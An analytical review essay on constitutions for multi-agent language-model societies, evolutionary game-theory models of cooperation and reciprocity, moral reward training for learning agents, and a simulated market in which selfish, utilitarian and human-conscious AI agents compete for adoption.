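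The baselines were also easy to beat. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't contain the score formula. The prompt also limits each agent to carrying one resource at a time, but their description of the environment includes no such limit. Neither baseline shows what a person who knew the game and could test a few drafts would have written.

The scores don't fit the published description of the game either. Agents gather one unit per turn, and eliminations leave them only 180 turns in total, so they could gather at most 180 of the 300 units the projects need. But 91% productivity requires about 270. The program that produced the scores must differ from the published description, so anyone who rebuilt the game from that description would probably get different results.

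### What raised the score

The winning constitution has seven rules. The first, "Deposit First", begins: "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." The other rules cover avoiding elimination, gathering, choosing where to go, sharing a surplus, reporting rich squares and avoiding conflict.

Agents under the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution talked too much. One agent that was already holding wood used its turn to announce that it was going to deposit the wood. They took an average of 3.2 turns to deposit what they had gathered, compared with 1.1 under the evolved constitution. One run under the evolved constitution contained only three broadcasts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents with the same specific rules can predict one another and have little need to talk.

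Talking less seems to explain only part of the improvement. In the search log, the best constitution's productivity rose from 31% to 83% between iterations 11 and 18, while messages and gifts fell only from 33% to 25% of actions. Kumar and colleagues credit this jump to a rule that sends each agent towards whatever its team lacks most. "Deposit First" appeared at iteration 23 and nearly ended the talking, but productivity rose by only another 12 percentage points. Nobody removed the rules one at a time, as Montes and Sierra did with their taxes and fines, so we don't know how much each one contributes.

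### Rules that the agents vote on

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, May 2026) compared evolved constitutions with rules that agents make for themselves. The deliberating agents began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted without debating first, adopting those that won a majority. Other groups had no constitution. Each condition had ten runs in each of three games, and every run had six agents on GPT-OSS-120B and an Overseer.

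The first game is the gridworld, extended to 80 turns. The second is a public goods game in which each of six players receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If all six put in everything, each earns 15. If one keeps its tokens while the rest put in everything, it earns 22.5 and they each earn 12.5. Players can also punish one another, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target. In the third game, agents trade goods to meet private goals. The table gives average stability scores, including extra runs of the public goods game with smaller multipliers.

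| Game | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly did best in the gridworld and in the original public goods game. Their results also varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation in the gridworld of 0.017, against 0.091 for deliberation. Deliberation's lead over having no constitution in the gridworld could easily be due to chance, as could all the differences in trading. The evolved gridworld constitution has the same seven rule names, in the same order, as the one from February, so this part of the experiment looks more like a retest of those rules than a new discovery.

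The two methods produced different kinds of rule. The evolved constitution for the public goods game tells each player to contribute 10 tokens every round, announce that it will do so, and, if anyone gave less, spend one token that round on punishment. Deliberating agents wrote policies about minimum contributions, redistribution and relief funds. One group required every player to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth and declared that any shortfall would be "automatically adjusted", but nothing in the program adjusts it. Like the tax model's fines, these policies are norms for an institution to carry out, but this society had no such institution.

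### Did punishment make the difference?

None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed costly punishment, a rule requiring an agent to give up something of its own to reduce another agent's payoff. But 29 of them adopted penalties for someone else to administer. Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the evolved rules' advantage.

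The evidence for both claims is thin. Only the public goods game has an action designed for punishment, and none of its ten groups proposed punishment. If each group had a one-in-four chance of proposing it, all ten would still fail to do so about 6% of the time. The other claim relies on only one evolved constitution for that game.

The prompts also differed. The search prompt listed the punishment action and gave the score formula, and an evaluator was prompted to judge whether the rules resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The deliberation prompts that Niranjani and colleagues print mention neither punishment nor free-riding, although the players had read about punishment in the game's instructions. Deliberating agents might propose punishment more often if their prompt listed it as an option.

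It is also unclear whether the punishment rule had any effect. Productivity under the evolved constitution was almost exactly what six agents would achieve by contributing everything for as long as they lived, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The appendix defines conflict in this game as spending on punishment, and the recorded figure is zero in every run. The threat of punishment may have kept agents contributing, or they may just have followed the instruction to contribute 10. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that different social processes can produce similar outcomes, so researchers need to isolate the mechanisms. They could do that here by deleting the punishment rule and running the game again.

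The recorded zero may be wrong. When the multiplier is 1, contributing only moves tokens between players, so average wealth should be the same under any constitution. Yet groups without a constitution ended up about 13% poorer than those with the evolved one. Punishment is the only action in the published rules that destroys wealth, so unless agents lost income in some unreported way, the agents without a constitution were probably punishing one another. The evolved rule may have helped by limiting punishment to one token a round.

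### When the game changes

To test whether rules still work after the incentives change, Niranjani and colleagues reused the constitution that had evolved at a multiplier of 1.5 with smaller multipliers. At 0.75, six players who contribute everything turn 60 tokens into 45, so each earns 7.5 instead of the 10 it could have kept. The evolved constitution still requires them to contribute everything, and it drops from first place to last. Deliberating groups beat those without a constitution at every multiplier, which Niranjani and colleagues attribute to agents writing rules for the game they are playing. They suggest evolving a first draft and letting agents amend it.

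The score does not show how badly the evolved rules did. Players following them earned half as much at 0.75 as at 1.5, but their society's score rose slightly, from 0.472 to 0.477. The score is average wealth divided by what full contribution would earn, and that benchmark also halves. A designer who monitored only the score would not see that the rule had begun to make everyone poorer.

### What the score rewards

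In the 80-turn gridworld, the Overseer eliminates all six agents by turn 60. The highest-scoring society finished both projects but had no survivors. Its score of 0.500 is twice what the helpful, harmless and honest agents averaged in February, when two of the six survived. For the shorter game, Kumar and colleagues required a successful society to complete both projects and have a survivor on each team. Even the evolved constitution's best average in February, 0.577, corresponds to 95% completion, so it never met that standard, but the score doesn't reflect this failure.

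The score also penalizes violence only lightly. In the February game, an attack lowers it by 0.02 and an extra death by 0.05, so a fatal attack would raise the score overall if it increased average completion by more than 14 percentage points. After the tenth attack or theft, further ones carry no penalty of their own. None of the published winners recommends unprovoked violence, and the search quickly dropped the hostile rules it started with. The same search might keep such rules in a game where killing helped production more.

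Some of the winning rules make sense only because of the score. The seventh forbids attacking or stealing unless someone has attacked the agent in the same turn, and its stated reason is "Minimizing conflict protects score." It beat a "be harmless" rule whose stated reason, that conflict hurts everyone, would still apply outside the simulation.

The second rule requires each agent to deposit more than the lowest-depositing teammate. Not every agent can succeed, because one must come last. If they all try, output rises, but the Overseer still eliminates four agents. Generosity can lower the score. A constitution called "Altruistic Helper" scored only 0.22 because agents gave resources to one another instead of depositing them.

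Kumar and colleagues tested 27 combinations of weights for productivity, survival and conflict, and the evolved constitution always beat the two they compared it with. The evolved constitution matches the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution on survival and conflict and beats it on productivity, so it must win whenever productivity has a positive weight. A more informative test would also measure something the score leaves out, such as how evenly the agents share the work.

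### Opponents who follow other rules

A company's agents will also meet agents with different instructions. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) put three cooperative agents with the February constitution against three agents whose hostile rules had evolved for 30 generations. They used a larger grid and no Overseer. The hostile team never caught up, and its score was 0.27 lower on average. But the constitution had survived because the evolved attackers were weak. A handwritten 20-line program, which walked to the nearest opponent and attacked, killed all three cooperative agents by turn 8.

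Changing the environment helped the cooperative team more than any new rule did. When lone attacks succeeded 5% of the time and joint attacks 60%, the hostile team's average deficit grew to 0.66, because its members struggled to attack together.

The same experiments show that a search's results can get worse over time when it tests each candidate only a few times. With two simulations per candidate, a search for purely destructive rules peaked at 0.871 out of 1 and then fell to 0.508, whereas with five it ended at 0.825. The February search used two simulations per candidate and the May searches used one, so luck probably influenced which rules they kept. Most of the arms-race results also come from single runs.

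These studies share several authors and always use six agents, so they don't provide independent confirmation. The researchers didn't test the February or May constitutions on a second language model, and in February they left larger populations and transfer to other environments for future work. Most of the rules couldn't transfer as written because they refer to wood, gems, tiles and the Overseer. The broader lesson that specific rules in a fixed order produce steadier behaviour than general principles might apply elsewhere, but "contribute 10" became harmful once the multiplier changed because it was so specific.

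### Choosing a few constitutions by hand

Chassang (2026) rejects this kind of search in *Interactive Alignment*. He argues that simulations are slow and expensive and that their results depend on prompt wording and the choice of model, so trying constitutions by brute force is "neither feasible nor informative". He instead uses a mathematical model to pick a few promising constitutions and tests only those.

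His society has 100 farms, run by agents that use OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each farm grows barley or hops and must trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. It can then give the beer to humans or invest it in taking over more farms. Unlike the agents in the evolved-constitution studies, these agents revise their own constitutions after every round. He tested each starting constitution in ten runs of 100 rounds.

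| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Total beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Give less to ungenerous partners, and relax the trade rules when giving is low | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

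All four constitutions begin with an instruction to give away half the beer, at least to a generous partner, but the agents gave less over time under each of them. With the first three, the share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. A constitution that wins a search in which its text stays fixed might therefore not last in agents that edit their own instructions.

Refusing to trade is also a form of punishment. The rule against trading with ungenerous farms raised the amount that humans received by 44%. Making the farms even stricter increased the humans' share but hardly changed the amount they received, because the refused trades reduced production. The refusals depend on each farm being able to read its partner's constitution before trading. Chassang notes that checking whether an agent follows its published constitution might require a company to reveal trade secrets.

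## Rules that evolve or are learned inside the population

Chassang chose his farms' initial constitutions, and the agents then rewrote them. In other models, nobody chooses the rules. Agents copy neighbours who are doing well, have offspring that inherit their habits, or learn by trial and error, and the researcher watches which behaviours spread. The researcher still sets the payoffs and usually lists the possible strategies, but doesn't select rules by a score for the whole society, as the program that searched for constitutions did. A rule spreads if it benefits the agents that follow it, even when another rule would be better for everyone.

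### When reciprocity can spread among defectors

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each round. In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, by Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, a player who cooperates loses 2 and the other player gains 5. Two cooperators therefore earn $R = 3$ each, and two defectors earn $P = 0$. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns $T = 5$ and the cooperator gets $S = -2$. Because $T > R > P > S$, defecting earns more in a single round, whatever the other player does. The repeated game also requires $2R > T + S$, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

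Suppose each pair plays $m$ rounds on average. Defectors always defect. Reciprocators play tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. Over a whole encounter they earn:

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | $3m$ | $-2$ |
| Defector | $5$ | $0$ |

If a share $x$ of a large population are reciprocators and pairs form at random, reciprocators earn $f_R = 3mx - 2(1-x)$ on average and defectors earn $f_D = 5x$. The replicator equation describes how the share changes when agents copy or inherit successful strategies:

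$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_R - f_D) = x(1-x)\bigl[3(m-1)x - 2\bigr].$$

Reciprocators spread when the bracket is positive, which means when

$$x > x^{*} = \frac{2}{3(m-1)}.$$

If players meet for only one round, the bracket is −2 and reciprocators die out from any starting share. To spread, they must make up more than 67% of the population with two rounds, 17% with five, and 7.4% with ten. At ten rounds and a share of 5%, reciprocators have an average payoff of −0.4 and defectors 0.25, so reciprocators die out. At a share of 10%, the payoffs are 1.2 and 0.5, so reciprocators take over.

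A few reciprocators scattered among defectors therefore always fail, but they can succeed if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. A reciprocator that meets another with probability $r$ earns $3mr - 2(1-r)$, while the defectors around it earn almost nothing. With ten rounds ($m = 10$), it earns more than they do once $r$ exceeds 6.25%.

Everyone scores 30 over ten rounds under universal reciprocity and 0 under universal defection, yet both are stable. A search that scored whole societies would always pick reciprocity, whereas the outcome of selection depends on each strategy's starting share of the population. Selfish learners can also get stuck in defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes learners that keep adjusting their strategy towards whatever scores best at the moment, and they end up at universal defection from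 a large range of starting points. Populations whose members learn at different speeds can avoid this, even though every member remains selfish. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect.

Universal reciprocity is also less secure than the equation implies. Agents that cooperate unconditionally earn just as much in such a society, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once they exceed about 56% of the population, a defector earns more than 30 and defection returns. Mistakes also do damage. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a run of alternating defections, which with these payoffs cuts their average income from 3 a round to 1.5. A more generous version, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it.

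### Predictions, promises and apologies

Pereira and co-authors, including Han, Santos and Lenaerts, tested whether simple mental abilities increase cooperation. They gave some agents such an ability, let agents replace their strategies with more successful ones, and measured how much cooperation emerged.

One ability is recognising intentions, which means estimating whether a partner will cooperate next from the partner's signals and the trust built up in their past games. The agent accounts for the effect of its own past defections but does not know the partner's reputation among others. Agents with this ability cooperated more and had fewer misunderstandings after mistakes.

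Unlike reciprocity, commitment can work even when partners meet only once. Before playing, a proposer gives up some of its payoff to offer its partner a deal. If the partner refuses, they don't play. If it accepts and then defects, it owes compensation. The population also includes agents that try to take advantage of these deals. Fake committers accept the deal and defect anyway. Commitment free-riders never propose a deal, cooperate if someone else proposes one, and otherwise defect.

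Suppose a deal costs 1 to arrange and two proposers split the cost. (The cost is illustrative, and the other payoffs are those above.) Proposers earn 2.5 each among themselves, so any compensation above 2.5 makes faking unprofitable. Free-riders are harder to remove. A free-rider that meets a proposer earns 3 and leaves the proposer with 2, but two free-riders earn nothing together. If $x$ is the share of proposers, the two types do equally well when

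$$2.5x + 2(1-x) = 3x, \qquad x = 0.8.$$

The population settles at four proposers to every free-rider. Only meetings between two free-riders, which are 4% of all meetings, end in defection. That is a good result for a one-round game, but it doesn't provide a single rule for a real agent, because proposing and free-riding have the same average payoff and selection keeps both.

Pereira and Saptawijaya report that commitment produced more cooperation than costly punishment did without a prior agreement. Agents did even better when they offered deals only if unsure of a partner's intentions, especially where deals were expensive and cooperation valuable. Apologies needed both a prior commitment and compensation large enough to be sincere. Committed agents settled on much costlier apologies than uncommitted ones, which helped to expose agents who never apologise. In groups that produce a shared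 good, agents can refuse to produce it unless everyone commits, or they can limit what uncommitted members get from it. Limiting access worked better, particularly in larger groups.

All these agents switch between strategies that the researchers wrote, so a population can't discover a new one.

### A stable society of thieves

In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) left the rules more open. They placed 200 agents on a 30-by-30 grid and gave each five to seven rules. Each rule has up to two conditions, such as "the closest agent is under 10 rounds old and my health is below 20", and an action (wander, forage, steal or share). An agent loses 10 units of health each round. It gains up to 20 by foraging or 25 by stealing, and it gives away a quarter of its health when it shares.

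Agents live for at most 100 rounds and can mate once they are 18 rounds old and have 50 units of health. A child takes each part of its rules from one parent or the other at random, with a 2% chance of mutation. Spronck and Berendsen ran the society for 20,000 rounds and defined its common moral sense as the mix of actions that adults took in the last 5,000 rounds. They class stealing as "destructive egoism" and sharing as "true altruism". The table gives averages over 20 runs, and wandering makes up the remaining actions.

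| Version of the society | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, and parents that feed them by instinct | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, no stealing, 900 agents | 82.1% | excluded | 15.5% |
| Agents remember who helped or robbed them | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation depends on the balance of gifts and thefts | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
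| One gift earns a good reputation for life | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| One theft earns a bad reputation for life | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The basic society was stable, even though nearly half of its adults' actions were thefts. Since an agent needs 10 units a round and a cell of food yields at most 20, roughly half of all actions have to bring in new food. The agents were therefore stealing almost as often as their society could survive. The modellers had also made stealing worth more to an agent than eating.

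Sharing became common only after the researchers removed stealing and made children too weak to survive without help. Even then, only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. Those 20 almost had to include generous parents, because a society without them would have lost its children.

A lasting bad reputation more than halved stealing. Agents evolved rules for robbing known thieves, and many thieves died before they could mate. Robbing thieves works like a punishment, but the classification counts it as destructive egoism, just like robbing an innocent neighbour.

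Reputation had a larger effect in Hegde and colleagues' simulations. They gave each of 250 agents one of five fixed levels of ethics and occasional chances to donate or steal 20 units, and news of each act reached 80% of the population. The least ethical agents were richer at first but much poorer after 1,500 rounds. However, the program made every agent cooperate less with those its neighbours thought badly of, a response that Spronck and Berendsen's agents would have had to evolve and mostly didn't.

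Spronck and Berendsen conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve in a simple society "given the right circumstances", which they think makes an evolutionary origin of human morals more credible. Their results support the opposite emphasis at least as strongly, because theft evolved by default, while altruism needed circumstances that the researchers had to look for.

### Learners with moral motives

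Agents can also learn within a lifetime. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every move it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

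The situation $s$ is what both players did in the previous round, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01, and the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight on future rewards, is 0.9. A selfish learner's reward is its own payoff. The researchers wrote the other learners' rewards to represent moral motives, and each agent learns which actions serve its motive.

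In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The last two columns, calculated from these payoffs, show the value of each motive against a player that always defects.

| Motive | Reward for each move | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | 1 | 2 |
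| Utilitarian | Both payoffs added together | 5 | 4 |
| Duty | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs as a share of their total | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |

Tennant and colleagues let each pair play 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, dutiful and kind learners always cooperated with one another, and a selfish learner exploited them in every run. The utilitarian learner keeps cooperating because its losses are smaller than the selfish player's gains, and its reward ignores who gets what. The dutiful learner's reward neither penalises nor encourages self-defence, so its choice may depend on how the program breaks ties.

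Only the equality learner defended itself. But mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality learners ended up defecting half the time. They also exploited the other moral learners in 15–20% of runs, although longer training slowly made them cooperative. An agent that weighted equality and kindness equally behaved like the kind agent and was just as easy to exploit.

So a good motive doesn't guarantee a rule that can survive among selfish players. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, had already built agents with rules that can. These agents start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and then try to return to cooperation, much like tit-for-tat, but in games with many possible moves. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of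 Learning Agents*, later studied moral learners in mixed populations instead of pairs.

### Moral rewards for language models

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used similar rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. The prompt listed the payoffs and the players' last moves, and labelled the options "action1" and "action2" so that the model wouldn't repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. During training, the model played against tit-for-tat or another model, and training made rewarded answers more likely.

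A model rewarded with its own payoff learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. This didn't serve its own interest, because steady defection against tit-for-tat earns 4 once and then 1 a round, while cooperation earns 3 every round. The training probably taught it to maximise its next payoff instead of its total. The model trained on the duty reward almost never defected against a cooperator, and the one trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated. Models trained on selfish rewards for the first half of training and moral rewards for the second half became less selfish, and in later tests they played much like those trained only on moral rewards.

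The models then played four other games, with new names for the actions. The duty rule transferred well. The utilitarian model cooperated almost everywhere, including in a game where defection gives the highest total. "Cooperate" and "do what maximises the total" lead to the same action in the prisoner's dilemma, just as several fishing rules did in a full lake, so the training couldn't teach the model which rule its designers meant.

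The duty reward also left open how an agent should respond to defection. After an opponent defected, the language models trained on this reward mostly defected in return, whereas the 2023 learners trained on the same reward kept cooperating and were exploited.

Such models may not have a stable rule at all. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites findings that language models often give different verdicts on the same moral dilemma when researchers ask again, and tries to measure whether the agents have coherent policies. Behavior also depends on the game. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, perhaps because the public goods game lets a player contribute part of what it has.

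Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, looked for altruism in models they hadn't trained for it. They placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. Residents are happiest when their neighbourhood is half full. If $\rho$ is the share of places taken, each resident's happiness is $2\rho$ up to a half and $1.5-\rho$ above it, so residents are happier in a neighbourhood that is over half full than in one that is under half full by the same amount.

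This creates a dilemma. If an agent moves from a neighbourhood of 20 residents to one of 30, its own happiness rises from 0.80 to 0.88. But the 19 residents it leaves behind each lose 0.04 and the 30 it joins each lose 0.02, so total happiness falls by 1.28.

Li and colleagues ran each society on a single model, with and without a public message board. The table compares total happiness with the best possible total. A move counts as altruistic if it raised the total without making the mover happier.

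| Model | Share of best total, no board | Share of best total, with board | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 94% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

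They call the first three models "adaptive egoists" and the others "altruistic optimizers", and regard the difference as a built-in trait. The models clearly behaved differently, but the altruism was hardly spontaneous, since the instructions told every agent to consider total happiness as well as its own. Some percentages may also come from very few moves. For example, Gemini's figures without the board are consistent with 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

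No agent in this experiment learned from its payoffs or reproduced, and altruists never shared a society with egoists. The results therefore reflect habits the models acquired in training. They don't show whether those habits would last in a population where successful behavior spreads.

### From what survives to what is right

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't derive what people ought to do from facts alone. An evolutionary model may explain why a rule exists, but someone who wants to give that rule to a robot needs a reason to think it is good. The rule's survival can't be that reason, because bad rules survive too. Spronck and Berendsen's thieves had a stable society, and universal defection is stable however many rounds the players expect.

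Hostility to outsiders can be just as stable. In a population split equally between red and blue agents, suppose each agent reciprocates with its own colour and always defects against the other. With ten rounds per encounter and the payoffs from the first example, everyone averages 15 per encounter instead of the 30 they could earn by cooperating with both colours. An agent that tries tit-for-tat with the other colour loses 2 in each of those encounters and averages 14, so selection removes it.

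A modeller can accept all this and claim only that evolution tests whether a rule is feasible. Unconditional cooperation fails that test because defectors exploit it, and this is useful to know before putting the rule in a robot. But a rule's stability depends on the payoffs, which people can change, as the commitment deals did. It also depends on how agents reproduce. Robots don't starve or breed, so a company can keep an "unstable" rule in its own machines as long as it accepts the losses.

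Contractarians offer a stronger link between the model and morality. They justify a rule by showing that each person has reason to agree to it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational, self-interested person would become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people expected to do the same. Let $r$ be the share of such people, $p$ the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that an ordinary maximiser fools one of them. With the first example's payoffs and a single round, constraint pays if

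$$3pr - 2q(1-r) > 5qr, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{2}{3r}.$$

If half the population is constrained, its members must recognise one another more than 2.3 times as often as others fool them.

Agreement is a better test than survival for the feud, because both colours would gain by ending it. But agreement offers less protection to anyone with nothing to offer in return. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and some people with severe disabilities.

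In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's idea into competing programs. Hegde and colleagues count the book among the first works to combine ethics with computer simulation. Danielson favoured a player that cooperates only when it must to secure the other player's cooperation. This player does well, partly because it exploits players that cooperate unconditionally. Self-interested agents might all have reason to adopt its rule, but most people would hesitate to call the rule moral.

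In *Natural Justice* (2005), Ken Binmore argued that societies usually have many stable arrangements open to them, and that norms of fairness evolved to select one without conflict. On this account, a simulation can help explain why people find an arrangement fair, but no standard outside the society's own norms makes it right. Pereira and Saptawijaya use evolution to fill a gap in contractualism, a related view, by explaining why people behave as though they had signed a contract when nobody did. Following Nicolas Baumard, they argue that people who treated partners fairly attracted more of them. This explains where a sense of fairness came from but doesn't show that its judgements are correct.

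They also adopt functionalism, comparing morality to software that can run on different machines. Artificial agents could then have a morality of their own instead of imitating ours. A functionalist may go further and define morality by its function, such as reconciling people's interests so that they can live together. Norms could then be judged by how well they serve that function, so the society of thieves could be criticised even though it is stable. But someone has to specify the function. If it is only to prevent open conflict, a rigid caste system might serve it well. Adding fair treatment to the function means making a moral judgement before running any simulation.

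## Whether people and firms would adopt the best rule

Even after someone has made that moral judgement, run the simulations and found the best rule, somebody still has to install it in an agent. People who buy their own agents have reason to choose the ones that serve them best, even when everyone would be better off if they all chose differently.

*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) calls this the societal value alignment problem. An AI system has to benefit its owner, or nobody will adopt it, and it has to benefit people who don't own one, or they won't accept others using it. The paper's simulation tests which kinds of AI do both. People in this model choose their own agents and can change their minds, whereas the researchers set the starting share of egoists in the mixed Sugarscape societies.

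### A market for agents

The model has 500 people who meet in pairs. At each meeting, both sides pick one of four actions, and a random table sets what each of the 16 combinations pays. For each combination, the program draws a number $R$ between −3 and 3 and calculates the two payoffs:

$$u_1 = R + z_1|R|(\alpha-1), \qquad u_2 = -R + z_2|R|(\alpha-1).$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 2, and $\alpha$ is an inflation constant, set at 1.2. $R$ moves wealth from one side to the other, and the remaining terms create new wealth. With $\alpha$ at 1.2 and $R$ positive, the first side gains between $R$ and $1.4R$, and the second loses between $0.6R$ and $R$. One side loses in every outcome because the new wealth never covers its loss, so an AI can help its owner without harming others only on average, over many meetings.

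People see a distorted version of the payoff table. Their errors have a standard deviation of about 2 for the cleverest people and 4 for the least clever, compared with about 1.75 for the payoffs, so they are close to guessing. They play a Nash equilibrium of the table they see, a pair of actions from which neither side would gain by switching alone. An AI sees the true table and can predict what a human will do, but not what another AI will do.

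The following table is an illustration with payoffs from the model's range. Each cell gives the AI owner's payoff and then the human's.

| AI's action | Human picks Left | Human picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3 | −2, 2 |
| B | 2, −1 | −2, 2 |
| C | −2, 4 | −2, 3 |
| D | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is D and Right, where the human gains 1. If the human misreads the table and picks Left, the four types of AI do different things.

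| Type of AI | How it chooses against a human | Action | Owner | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Plays the equilibrium of the true table | D | 1 | −1 |
| Selfish | Predicts the human's action and takes the most it can | A | 3 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | Predicts the human's action and maximises the total | C | −2 | 4 |
| Human-conscious, accounts level | Picks the highest total among actions that profit its owner | B | 2 | −1 |
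| Human-conscious, in debt | Picks the highest total among actions that profit the human | C | −2 | 4 |

The human-conscious AI keeps one total of what its human opponents have earned against it and a second of what they would have earned against another human. Suppose the totals are equal and the AI picks B. If a human in its place would have picked D, the opponent would have lost 1 anyway, so the totals stay equal. If that human would have picked C, the first total is now 5 below the second, and the AI has to favour the next humans it meets to make up the difference. Those may not be the people who lost, so this type of AI protects humans as a group but not each individual.

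When two utilitarian AIs meet, they choose the combination of actions with the highest total payoff. AIs of the other types play the Nash equilibrium against each other.

### How an AI spreads

A person's wealth $f$ is the sum of the payoffs from meeting everyone once. The program repeatedly picks two people, $x$ and $y$, and $x$ copies $y$'s choice of AI, or $y$'s lack of one, with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(f_y-f_x)}}.$$

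$x$ copies $y$ 73% of the time if $y$ is 10 units richer, and over 99% of the time if $y$ is 50 units richer. People without an AI can adopt one only if their wealth exceeds its price of 37, which is a quarter of the average wealth in an all-human society. Switching types or giving up an AI is free.

Fernandes and colleagues started with 90% of people owning no AI and the other 10% split evenly among the four types. They ran each simulation for 20,000 steps and averaged the results of 20 runs. They also studied each type on its own. The table shows where adoption settled, with a compulsory utilitarian society for comparison.

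| AI on offer | Share who own one | Wealth without AI | Wealth with AI | Average wealth | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 149 | – | 149 | 0.17 |
| All four types | 54%, all selfish | −104 | 370 | 152 | 0.88 |
| Nash only | 60% | 38 | 229 | 152 | 0.38 |
| Selfish only | 25% | 31 | 510 | 151 | 0.70 |
| Human-conscious only | 40% | 172 | 168 | 170 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian only | 0% | 149 | – | 149 | 0.17 |
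| Utilitarian, compulsory | 100% | – | 378 | 378 | 0.08 |

When all four types compete, the selfish one wins. Its owners more than double their wealth and everyone else falls into debt, yet average wealth barely changes. The AI moves wealth to its owners and creates almost none. (The Gini index can exceed 1 when some people are in debt, so 0.88 doesn't mean that one person owns nearly everything.)

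These averages imply that when a selfish AI meets a human, the AI typically gains about 1.26 units and the human loses about 0.65. Two humans who meet gain 0.3 each. Every new owner therefore makes the remaining humans poorer. If only selfish AI is on sale, adoption stops at about a quarter of the population because the others can no longer afford one.

Selfish owners do best when all four types compete, but they average only 370, slightly less than everyone would have in the compulsory utilitarian society. People can't reach that society through individual purchases, because a utilitarian AI sacrifices its owner's interests to humans who don't reciprocate. Fernandes and colleagues think that even if everyone had a utilitarian AI, a single human could start a general move away from them.

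The human-conscious AI is the only type that people adopt voluntarily and that also leaves non-owners better off. Both groups end up about 13–15% richer than in a society without AI. (The researchers report a 23% gain for owners, but owners' wealth of 168 is only 13% more than the 149 in a society without AI.) Adoption stops at around 40%, where owning one no longer makes people richer than going without. If everyone owned one, average wealth would fall back to 149, because these AIs create extra wealth only when they meet humans.

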